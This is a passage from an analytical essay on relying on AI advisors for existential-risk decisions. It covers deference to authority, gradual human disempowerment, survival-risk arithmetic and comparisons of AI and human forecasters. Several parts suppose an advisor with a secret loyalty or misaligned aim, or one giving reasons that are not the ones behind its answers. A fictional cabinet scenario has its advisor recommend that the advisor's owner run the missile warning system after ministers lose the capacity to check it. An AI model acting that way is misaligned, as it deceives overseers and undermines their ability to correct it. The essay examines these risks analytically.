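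Goldman shows that a second expert's opinion adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who copies the first expert only 40 per cent of the time still adds nothing if he is as likely to copy a wrong answer as a right one. By this reasoning, a thousand copies of one AI model that share the same errors count as one opinion. Models from different companies may count as more than one, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

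Qualified judges can vouch for an expert through degrees, licences or personal recommendations. Goldman adds that if some experts have proved their skill, the people they train probably have similar skill. Independent testers can vouch for AI systems in much the same way as judges vouch for experts. But it is less safe to infer that a new version of a model is as skilled as the one it replaces, because it may be worse in some respects.

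Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs to show how interests can distort research. Of the reports funded by non-profit organizations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Someone who knows nothing about cancer can still find out who paid for a report. Similarly, a government can find out who owns an AI advisor and what else the owner sells, but it can't tell from a company's accounts whether the advisor has a secret loyalty or a misaligned aim.

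Goldman thinks an expert's record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. In 2001, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Novices can also see that a mechanic's repair works, or that a spacecraft has landed on the moon. Luck is an unlikely explanation for these successes because there were so many ways to get the answer wrong. Records may be easier to compile for AI systems than for people, since testers can put thousands of questions to the same system in a day. But a record covers only questions whose answers are now known, and it may not predict how an advisor behaves when the stakes are highest.

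A government choosing between AI advisors should therefore pay little attention to how well they argue. It would learn more from their track records, outside tests and their owners' interests.

### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that people who have found a reliable authority should set aside their own opinions. On her view, which philosophers call preemption, the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons for or against believing it, rather than being weighed alongside them. If the authority believed the opposite, the person would have the same reason to believe the opposite. Zagzebski adapted the view from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, and she thinks deferring in this way is justified when people conscientiously judge that following the authority will give them beliefs that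 better survive their own reflection.

A made-up example shows the appeal of preemption. An AI advisor and an official each answer the same hundred yes-or-no questions. The advisor gets 90 right and the official gets 70, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree on 34 questions, and the advisor will be right on 27 of those. If the official always adopts the advisor's answer, she gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in half the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 80 right on average.

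Critics reply that people should add the authority's judgement to their own reasons and give it the weight it deserves (the total evidence view). Christoph Jäger calls preemption a "Hobbesian approach" in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) and argues that it has problematic results. Jennifer Lackey argues in *To preempt or not to preempt* (2016) that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own. Arnon Keren accepts that an authority's view replaces other reasons but disputes Zagzebski's defence of preemption. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, he denies that a theory of political authority can explain why the replacement is justified.

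The same example supports the critics. The advisor gets ten answers wrong, and the official can expect to be right on seven of those. These seven errors appear among the 34 disagreements, where someone could investigate them, but only if she still forms her own opinion. She could get the benefits of both policies by writing down her own answer first, then following the advisor unless an investigation turns up a mistake. That would take time, and she would have to stay good enough at her job for her disagreements to be worth investigating.

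Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this dispute to AI systems. He thinks some could qualify as authorities, even without beliefs, because they are more reliable than human experts in a particular field. But he argues that the standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is a machine.

Lange's first worry is that an AI system with an excellent record will seem infallible. A doctor might notice something odd about a patient and assume the system has already taken it into account. He also worries that AI systems give few signs of failure. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, but a system can be wrong without any visible change in its behaviour. And if a system gives only a verdict, a doctor who sets aside her own reasons has no others to replace them.

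The last two objections apply more to a system that classifies X-rays than to a chatbot, which can express doubt and give reasons at length. They still partly apply to a chatbot, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

Lange proposes that people defer to a proven AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference when the question falls outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or when the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but in ordinary cases it comes close to preemption. How much the two differ in practice depends on how often people look for the exceptions and how good they are at spotting them.

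Lange hopes that looking for exceptions will keep human experts in practice and give them a continuing role in decisions. He concedes that few current AI systems meet his standards, although some specialized medical imaging systems come close, and that commercial pressure makes the standards hard to meet. The exception for unproven fields is especially awkward for advice about human survival. Nobody has tested an advisor on preventing human extinction over the next two centuries, so under the rule a government should not defer to one where it may most want help. This caution seems sensible, although the government's own judgement is equally untested.

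### How careful choices lead to collective dependence

So far the choice has belonged to one person or government that is free to take its time, but competition can remove that freedom. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Institutions serve human interests partly because they need humans as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need weakens as AI systems take over these roles. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to those that hand decisions to AI, and expect similar pressure between states.

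Dependence on AI advisors can spread even if nobody changes their mind, as long as companies that defer to their advisors grow faster than companies that check the recommendations. Suppose the companies that defer grow by 8 per cent a year and the companies that check grow by 5 per cent. If the companies that defer start with a tenth of the market, they will have about 31 per cent of it after fifty years and 65 per cent after a hundred.

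Dependence can also reinforce itself. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once people expect AI systems to take over a task, they have less reason to train for it. Fewer people can then do the task, which strengthens the case for using AI. In government, politicians might still pass the laws but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. People might need other AI systems to review the systems' decisions. Regulation would not necessarily help, because a state that protects people from AI-run companies gains power over those people just as it comes to need them less.

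Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough to prevent this. They argue from incentives and historical comparisons, but do not measure how strong the pressure is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt, though it would not restore skills they had already lost.

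### The right to overrule

Imagine a trading country whose constitution lets the cabinet overrule its AI advisor at any time. The country competes for shipping contracts with a neighbour that accepts its own advisor's recommendations within the hour. In the first year, ministers overrule their advisor ten times and lose all ten contracts. They misjudged the terms in six cases. In the other four they judged soundly but took three weeks, and the neighbour had already signed.

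A newspaper prints the list. Ministers learn that when a decision fails, they can blame the advisor if they followed it, but may have to resign if they overruled it. By the fifth year, nobody overrules it any more. The treasury closes the office that prepares independent assessments, since no minister reads them.

In the twelfth year, the advisor recommends letting its owner run the country's missile warning system, which would be faster and cheaper. Several ministers feel uneasy. But ministers felt uneasy before each of the ten lost contracts, and they no longer have staff who could tell them whether this case is different. The constitution still lets them refuse, but they meet the test for dependence because they would lose their shipping trade if they gave up the advisor, and they cannot competently judge its advice.

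Each step was reasonable given what the ministers knew, but they drew too broad a lesson from the ten losses, which were evidence about shipping contracts and not about missile warnings. Four of the losses also came from slowness alone and would not have happened if the neighbour had taken three weeks as well.

The neighbour has little reason to slow down on its own. Suppose a government gains 3 points if it decides faster than its rival and loses 3 if it decides more slowly, and each government that stops checking its advisor adds danger that lowers both countries' scores by 2. If both governments check, each scores 0. If only one stops, it decides faster and scores 1, while the other scores −5. If both stop, each scores −4. Whatever its rival does, a government scores one point more by not checking, so both stop and end up worse off than if both had checked.

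The result depends on the numbers. If each country lost 4 points instead of 2 for every government that stopped checking, speed would not be worth the danger, and both governments would keep checking without an agreement. Governments fall into the trap only if the advantage of speed is greater than their own share of the danger they add. That is easy to imagine for existential risks, because a government that adds to the danger shares the harm with the whole world and with future generations.

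### Is dependence bad in itself?

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Joshua Krook (2025) argues that people could lose something essential even if an AI system were perfectly aligned with them. Once the system makes much better decisions than humans do, people can either decide for themselves and live worse or obey it and live better. Krook compares obedience to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to make decisions for someone it considers incapable. Britney Spears continued to tour during the thirteen years she lived under one.

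Krook considers the objection that handing over decisions is often good. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. He replies by imagining a car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party because it is raining. In his view, the loss of autonomy is a harm that no reward can make up for.

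Many people would disagree with that last claim if the reward were the survival of humanity. Krook's two examples also differ in that a Waymo passenger can get out and take a bus, whereas Spears could not dismiss her guardian. This suggests that the conservatorship is so disturbing more because she could not end it than because someone else made decisions for her, good or bad. People might defer to AI systems on many questions without ending up in her position, as long as they could go back to deciding for themselves.

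Another reply is that people already depend on medicine and engineering that they cannot check. Few patients could assess a surgeon's reasons for operating, and few drivers could verify the calculations behind a bridge. Most people also could not give up surgery or bridges without unacceptable losses. Yet they are much safer than they would be if they set their own bones, so dependence isn't always dangerous.

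But this dependence is safe for reasons that may not apply to AI advice. It is usually clear whether a patient has recovered soon enough for others to learn from the result. Other surgeons and engineers can recognize bad work, and one bridge's collapse does not cause others to collapse. An AI system that reads X-rays can have the same safeguards if doctors follow up its diagnoses and keep reading some of the scans themselves. Few of these safeguards would apply to an AI system that tells every government how to prevent engineered pandemics over the next century. Its worst mistake might be discovered only during the pandemic it failed to prevent, and every government would have made the same mistake.

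## How the risk adds up over centuries

An advisor's worst mistake might come only once in many centuries, so a forecast for the next few decades is little help in deciding whether to rely on the advisor. Small risks also add up faster than people tend to expect. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of human extinction at 0.1 per cent a year. Matthew Rendall notes in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024) that at that rate, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

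### Constant risk and the time of perils

The simplest way to add up existential risk is a model that Thorstad takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century carries the same risk r, that every century humanity survives is worth the same, and that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up these chances for all future centuries gives the number of further centuries humanity can expect:

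expected centuries = (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect 4 more centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it can expect 999.

Thorstad concludes from this that if people removed all existential risk for one century, and the risk then returned to its old level, they would gain exactly one expected century, whether the old risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent. People would be sure to survive that century, but their expected future after it would be no longer than the one they face now. In this model, AI advice that lowers the risk for only one century can't add more than one expected century. Advice that lowers the risk in every century can add more, but less than one might hope if the risk starts high. Starting from 20 per cent, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century adds five-ninths of an expected century, and cutting it by nine-tenths adds 45.

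The gains are much larger if humanity is living through a time of perils. Thorstad models this as some number of centuries of high risk, followed by low risk forever. He considers an effort that lowers this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. This table gives the expected number of centuries gained.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
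|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

In Thorstad's example, the effort raises the chance of surviving two perilous centuries from 64 to 65.6 per cent. If the later risk is 0.01 per cent a century, survivors can expect 9,999 more centuries, so the effort adds 1.6 per cent of that, or about 160 centuries. If the later risk is 0.1 per cent, it adds only 16. Thorstad's text gives the gain of 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but this must be a slip, because his table and formula both give it for 0.01 per cent. Even an advisor hazard of 0.1 per cent a century, if it were the only risk left, would make the expected future a tenth as long as a hazard of 0.01 per cent would.

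### Adding an AI advisor

The same method can show how an AI advisor changes a civilization's prospects. Let h be the original hazard rate and e the share of it that good advice removes, so the residual hazard is (1 − e)h. Let a be the advisor hazard per century, and s the chance that introducing the advisor causes a catastrophe at the outset. If the civilization survives the introduction, its risk per century is about (1 − e)h + a. If we ignore s, the advisor lowers the risk whenever a is less than eh.

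The following example uses invented numbers. The original hazard is 10 per cent a century, close to the total implied by the Stern Review's figure. Good advice removes 80 per cent of it, the advisor hazard is 0.5 per cent a century, and introducing the advisor carries a one-time risk of 5 per cent. The last column assumes that the advice removes all of the original hazard.

| | No advisor | Advice removes 80% of the hazard | Advice removes all of the hazard |
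|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per century, after the introduction | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of surviving ten centuries | 35% | 74% | 90% |
| Expected further centuries | 9 | 37 | 189 |

The advisor is clearly worth having in this example, because it more than doubles the chance of surviving a thousand years and quadruples the expected length of the future. But it doesn't end the time of perils. Even if its advice eliminated every other danger, an advisor hazard of 0.5 per cent a century would limit the civilization's expected future to fewer than 200 centuries.

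How much the one-time risk matters depends on how far ahead people look. If they care only about the first century, the advisor in the middle column is worth introducing only if the one-time risk is below about 8 per cent. The limit rises to about 55 per cent if they want the best chance of surviving ten centuries, and to about 77 per cent if they want the largest expected number of centuries. People alive when the advisor is introduced would have good reason to object to the higher limits, since they would bear the risk and their distant descendants would get most of the benefit. A civilization could perhaps also lower the one-time risk by waiting.

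These figures treat all centuries as equally valuable. Thorstad also considers a future in which the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, perhaps because populations grow or lives improve. The total value is then (1 − r)/r² times that of the first century. On this assumption, the advisor in the middle column makes the future about 16 times as valuable instead of about 4 times. Recurring hazards, including the advisor's own, also matter more because they determine how many of the more valuable later centuries humanity reaches.

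### Replacing one advisor with another

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of existential risk. A state risk adds up for as long as a civilization stays in a given condition. A civilization faces a step risk only once, when it moves from one condition to another. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because if nobody can deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A state risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly, but a step risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait, because the danger doesn't usually depend on how long the step takes.

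The forum's page infers that most existential risk comes from steps, because natural risks are typically state risks and people create most of the risk. That doesn't seem to follow, because risks people create can be state risks too. Nuclear weapons, for example, remain dangerous for as long as anyone keeps them.

Introducing an AI advisor is a step, and a civilization that did it only once would not face that risk again. But developers replace AI systems often. If they introduce ten new advisors a century, and each introduction carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, they add about 1 per cent a century. Because this risk recurs, it belongs in the advisor hazard, which rises in the example from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent and reduces the expected future from 37 centuries to 26. The replacements would still make up for this added risk if the new advisors removed 90 per cent of the original hazard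 instead of 80, since that would bring the total hazard back to 2.5 per cent.

The outlook is better if people learn from each replacement. If the first carries a 0.1 per cent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 0.2 per cent however many replacements follow. Slower learning may also be good enough for practical purposes. If the second replacement carries half the risk of the first, the third carries a third, and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain eventually, but the risks of the first million replacements add up to only about 1.4 per cent.

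The advisor hazard can also grow while the advisor stays the same, for example because people get worse at checking its advice. Suppose an advisor removes 80 per cent of a hazard of 10 per cent per century, introducing it carries no risk, and its own hazard starts at 0.1 per cent in the first century and doubles every century. The civilization then has a 76 per cent chance of surviving the first seven centuries, compared with 48 per cent without an advisor. In the eighth century, however, the advisor hazard reaches 12.8 per cent, which is more than the 8 percentage points the advice removes. Over ten centuries, the chance of survival is 22 per cent with the advisor and 35 per cent without it.

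If the civilization gave up the advisor after seven centuries, it would have a 55 per cent chance of surviving all ten, which is better than either alternative. This assumes that people notice the growing danger in time and that their old defences still work. A civilization that has come to depend on its advisor may face a hazard well above 10 per cent if it stops using it. The doubling of the advisor hazard is also arbitrary. If the hazard grew by a tenth each century instead, it would take about 46 centuries to exceed the benefit, which would leave more time to react.

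### Not knowing the advisor hazard

In practice nobody will know exactly how dangerous an advisor is. Suppose a new advisor's hazard is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 5 per cent a century, and there are no other existential risks. The civilization can expect to last 9,999 centuries if the hazard is low and 19 if it is high, which averages to about 5,000. Averaging the hazards first, to about 2.5 per cent, would wrongly give 39 centuries.

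The average hazard falls from 2.5 per cent over time, because civilizations with the dangerous advisor tend to perish early and the survivors are increasingly likely to have the safe one. A civilization that has lasted ten centuries has about a 63 per cent chance of having the safe advisor, and one that has lasted a hundred has a 99 per cent chance. Assuming a constant hazard of 2.5 per cent makes little difference over ten centuries, giving a 78 per cent chance of survival instead of the correct 80 per cent. Over a hundred centuries, it gives 8 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

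This weakens the case for pessimism about the very long run. Thorstad is right that a long future requires a very low hazard, but a fair chance of a very low hazard is enough to make the expected future long.

The same arithmetic makes the expected number of centuries a poor measure of safety. If the advisor had only a 1 per cent chance of being the safe one, the civilization could still expect to last about 119 centuries, but it would have less than an even chance of lasting fourteen. Most of the expected centuries would come from the small chance that the advisor is safe. For people who care mainly about the next thousand years, the chance of surviving them is a better measure, because it depends much more on the possibility that the advisor is dangerous.

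### Could the advisor hazard approach zero?

The most hopeful argument starts from a claim in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it possible to preserve complicated values for an extremely long time. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and change their minds. Digital systems can keep exact copies of a set of values in many places, in case one is destroyed, and compare the copies to correct any differences.

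AI advisors that stored their aims with error correction would be in little danger of drifting from them by accident. Suppose a system keeps several copies of a piece of information, each with a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and at each check restores the version that most copies agree on. The chance of restoring a wrong version is about 0.03 per cent with three copies, about 0.001 per cent with five, and less than one in a billion with eleven.

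But these figures assume that the copies fail independently. If there is a 0.5 per cent chance each century that an attacker finds a flaw they all share and changes them together, adding more copies won't reduce that chance. Finnveden and his co-authors allow for this by making exceptions for worldwide catastrophes and intelligent action. They think an institution could also hold off challengers if most of the world's major powers had set it up and given it the means to defend itself. That might keep attackers out, but it would also make it very hard for anyone to correct the institution if it were wrong, and error correction would preserve any bad aims it had.

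Keeping an advisor's aims fixed wouldn't guarantee good advice either. The advisor would have to deal with weapons, diseases and political conflicts that nobody foresaw when it was built. It could learn about these without endangering its aims if it stored its aims separately from its knowledge. But present language models spread both through the same billions of numbers, so new training can change both. Developers could freeze the system, but then its knowledge would go out of date. If they replaced it with a better one, they would run the step risk again. Error correction therefore removes accidental drift from the advisor hazard, but leaves the risks from attackers, successors and new circumstances.

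Shulman has also argued that existential risk in general will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes seven reasons from his 2022 comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*. Wealth and technology would make people immune to natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization would stop biological threats, and countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive a nuclear winter. Industry could regrow from small local supply chains, and settlements in space could survive a disaster on Earth. Aligned AI would block misaligned AI. Advanced technology would also make policies stable, so that AI police might enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

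The reasons that don't mention AI are mostly reasons to expect the original hazard to fall. Some of those defences would also limit the harm from bad advice. Good air filtration, for example, gives the people in a building some protection even when the advisor has missed the outbreak. Space settlement would probably help less. Thorstad points out that it protects mainly against natural disasters, which make up a very small part of Ord's estimate of existential risk. Settlements that consulted the same AI advisor could also all make the same mistake. The reasons that do mention AI apply only if the AI systems are aligned and stay aligned, which is in doubt when we ask how large the advisor hazard is.

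If Shulman is right about the other defences, an advisor that once reduced risk could later add more than it removes. An advisor with a hazard of 0.5 per cent is well worth having when it removes 80 per cent of a 10 per cent hazard, or 8 percentage points. If better defences cut the original hazard to 0.5 per cent, the same advisor removes only 0.4 points and still adds 0.5, so the civilization would be slightly safer without it. The civilization would need to make its advisors safer as the rest of the world became safer, or be able to give them up.

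Even so, an imperfect advisor could help end the time of perils by giving civilization longer to reach safety. Shulman expects the world to move from one arrangement to another until it reaches a stable one. Suppose each century brings a 2.5 per cent chance of reaching a permanently safe arrangement. A civilization facing a 10 per cent hazard per century is four times as likely to perish as to reach safety in any century, so its chance of ever reaching safety is 20 per cent. With the advisor from the main example, the hazard falls to 2.5 per cent and the chance of reaching safety rises to 50 per cent, or 47.5 per cent after allowing for the one-time risk. This seems a stronger case for AI advice than the hope that the advisor hazard will vanish. However, it assumes that the stable arrangement will be a safe one, and a tyranny that nobody can remove would also be stable.

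### Waiting for a safer system

Waiting to introduce a risky technology may make it safer, but other dangers continue in the meantime. The best-known models of this trade-off are about superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human), but the same reasoning applies to an AI advisor whose introduction could go badly wrong.

McAleese (2022) estimates in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and other state risks add only about 0.003 per cent a year. If those were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years to build superintelligence with little additional risk.

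The choice is harder because other new technologies also bring step risks. Using Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangers, McAleese puts these at about 8 per cent over the century, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. An aligned superintelligence could help humanity through those risks if it came first. Spread evenly over a century, 8 per cent is about 0.08 per cent a year, so at McAleese's estimated rate of progress, another year of alignment research would still be worth the delay. Eventually progress would slow, and further delay would add more risk than it removed. McAleese therefore favours delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would allow more time for alignment without leaving humanity exposed to the other risks. McAleese acknowledges that the estimates are rough guesses, and the rate of progress on alignment is especially uncertain.

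McAleese's model also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end all further existential risk, which amounts to setting the advisor hazard at zero after the step. The hazard would be zero only if the system and all its successors stayed aligned and nobody captured them. If some recurring hazard remains, people should spend part of the waiting time reducing it. In the example where advice removes all other risk, the advisor hazard is 0.5 per cent a century and the step risk is 5 per cent. Eliminating the step risk would lengthen the expected future from 189 to 199 centuries, whereas halving the advisor hazard would lengthen it to 379.

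In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the point of view of people already alive and compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for someone with a fatal heart disease. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to build superintelligence now or never, building it would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent.

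When people can choose the timing, Bostrom often finds it best to develop the system quickly and then pause before releasing it. He assumes safety research will go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years, because after that safety improves more slowly while people continue to die of other causes. He adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

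Bostrom's model also lets developers test the system and adjust its release date based on the results. A system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. Testing therefore exposes very dangerous systems quickly, but a system with a 5 per cent risk would pass ten tests in a row about 60 per cent of the time. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails.

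The recurring advisor hazard hardly matters from this point of view. An extra risk of 0.5 per cent a century would reduce the life expectancy of 1,400 years to about 1,310, which people with 40 years left would still find very attractive. For a civilization that could otherwise last for millions of years, the same 0.5 per cent is a severe limit. Bostrom leaves future generations to later work, but notes his 2003 finding that very long delays can be best for them if waiting lowers existential risk. Anyone who uses his new model to justify an early start therefore has to explain why the interests of existing people should decide the matter.

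Economists have asked more broadly whether faster technological progress makes survival more or less likely. In the simplest model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the hazard at each moment depends only on the level of technology. If X is the sum of the hazard over all future time, the chance of surviving for ever is exp(−X), which is 37 per cent when X is 1 and zero when X is infinite. A civilization that stops at today's level of technology keeps today's hazard for ever, which makes X infinite, so it is certain to perish eventually.

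If technology eventually makes the world safer, faster progress shortens the dangerous period. With a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe each year, a civilization has a 67 per cent chance of surviving a dangerous period of forty years and an 82 per cent chance of surviving one of twenty. Wealth can also help, because richer societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes existential risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

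Thorstad criticized an earlier model by Aschenbrenner for treating consumption as the main cause of existential risk, when most people who worry about AI and bioterrorism blame technology. The newer model deals with that objection by linking the hazard directly to technology. Two of his other doubts still apply. Governments may spend too little on safety, since each country bears only part of the danger and would like the others to pay. Safety technology can also be dangerous itself. A system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it, and Ord thinks research into such systems would be a bad idea. An AI advisor is another safety technology with its own hazard.

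Faster progress is also less attractive if the danger lies in making discoveries, as it may when developers introduce a new AI advisor. If developers go through the same series of advisors in half the time and the hazard per year doubles, the total risk stays the same, but if the hazard quadruples because people have less time to learn from each system, the total risk doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore find that the effect of speed is ambiguous when the risk comes from discoveries.

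The effect of faster technological growth on total risk is also ambiguous when safety policy improves at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. In one example, the hazard is proportional to the level of technology, and policy reduces it by a factor that grows with the square of time. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, the total risk is finite and the civilization may survive forever. If technology grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and the civilization is certain to perish eventually, even though its policy improves at the same rate. Inspectors who need a certain number of years to learn how an AI advisor fails could be in a similar position, because they won't learn faster when developers release new advisors more often.

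## How AI advisors compare with human expert institutions

The original hazard in these models already includes the mistakes of human advisors. Governments ask intelligence agencies whether a rival will attack and ask health institutes how far a virus will spread, and some of the answers are badly wrong. Optimists about AI advice therefore argue that people should judge an AI advisor against the fallible institutions it would assist or replace, not against perfection.

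As with an AI advisor, a minister can't check most of what an intelligence agency tells her. Agencies also have budgets to defend, and the cancer drug reports that Goldman cites suggest that funding can strongly sway researchers. Suppose a civilization faces a 10 per cent hazard, of which 2 percentage points come from bad human advice. Replacing the human advisors with an AI that adds 0.5 points would lower the hazard to 8.5 per cent, even though the civilization's safety would then depend on the AI.

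Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, makes a similar comparison. AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, trust their reasoning too much or miss connections, but human forecasters make the same mistakes. However, this argument is weaker where human forecasters have a good record, and their record varies a great deal.

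### The human record

The best-known study of expert forecasting is psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Most questions had three possible answers, such as a quantity rising, falling or staying about the same, and the experts gave a probability for each. On average they scored worse than if they had given each answer a one-in-three chance. They did hardly any better in their own field than well-informed people from other fields, and simple statistical rules beat both groups.

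Knowledgeable people can score worse than someone who gives every answer equal odds, because forecasting scores penalise overconfidence. The standard Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. On a question with three possible answers, equal odds always score 0.67. An expert who gives her favourite answer 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, and whose favourite is right 60 per cent of the time, scores about 0.70 on average. She knows far more than someone who picks at random, but her overconfidence raises her score by more than her knowledge lowers it. Tetlock also found that experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who explained everything by one big idea.

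Later work showed that some people forecast much better than this. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team that recruited thousands of volunteers and each year picked out the most accurate 2 per cent, whom they called superforecasters. In a 2015 paper, Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

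An AI advisor therefore has to beat a higher standard than the one set by the experts in Tetlock's first study. But most officials don't have superforecasters, and for most decisions the alternative to an AI forecast is an official's hunch. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars.

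The superforecasters' record also provides little evidence about how well they can forecast the distant future. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of the experts in the earlier study fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Advice on existential risk often concerns dangers decades away, and nobody has shown that any human institution can foresee those reliably.

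Experts can also all be wrong in the same direction, as in their forecasts about AI. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, asked a panel of specialists how well the best AI system would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent before the institute published the results. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress, as experts and superforecasters had in its earlier study of three other benchmarks.

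A reader of the report replied that the test had only 15 problems, so 33 per cent means five solved. Each of the leading models at the time of the survey had solved only one, but together they had solved three. The advance was therefore smaller than the scores suggest. Still, an expert who expects a result in five years and sees it within weeks or months has made a large error.

The best AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year, as have the best human forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's essay *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of mathematics' seven famous Millennium Problems that year. The essay counts this forecast among their failures. One explanation is that good forecasters start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when a field changes quickly. Some experts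 think the repeated errors need no special explanation, because all AI capabilities are linked and one underestimate would produce many wrong forecasts at once. Either way, a government that replaced its human forecasters with AI ones would still have underestimated AI.

### How AI forecasters perform now

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that researchers have to measure forecasting skill by comparing forecasters with each other, because anyone can get a perfect record on easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench, which scores forecasts on a scale where, according to Epoch AI, 100 per cent is perfect and 50 per cent corresponds to an uninformed guess. Half the score comes from "dataset" questions, which software generates from data on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The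 other half comes from "market" questions, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These more often concern one-off events.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the ForecastBench leaderboard of 20 April 2026, on which the superforecasters' median forecast scored 70.9 and the best AI system, from the company Cassi, scored 67.9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also became the first AI system to rank above them on market questions.

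The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the AI systems answered different questions, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute lists this as the main weakness. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, raises further objections. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters argue that many questions reward access to data more than judgement, and that if the institute tests enough AI systems, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known answers mostly have very short horizons. The human score on market questions, which makes up half the total score, rested on just 56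 questions in April.

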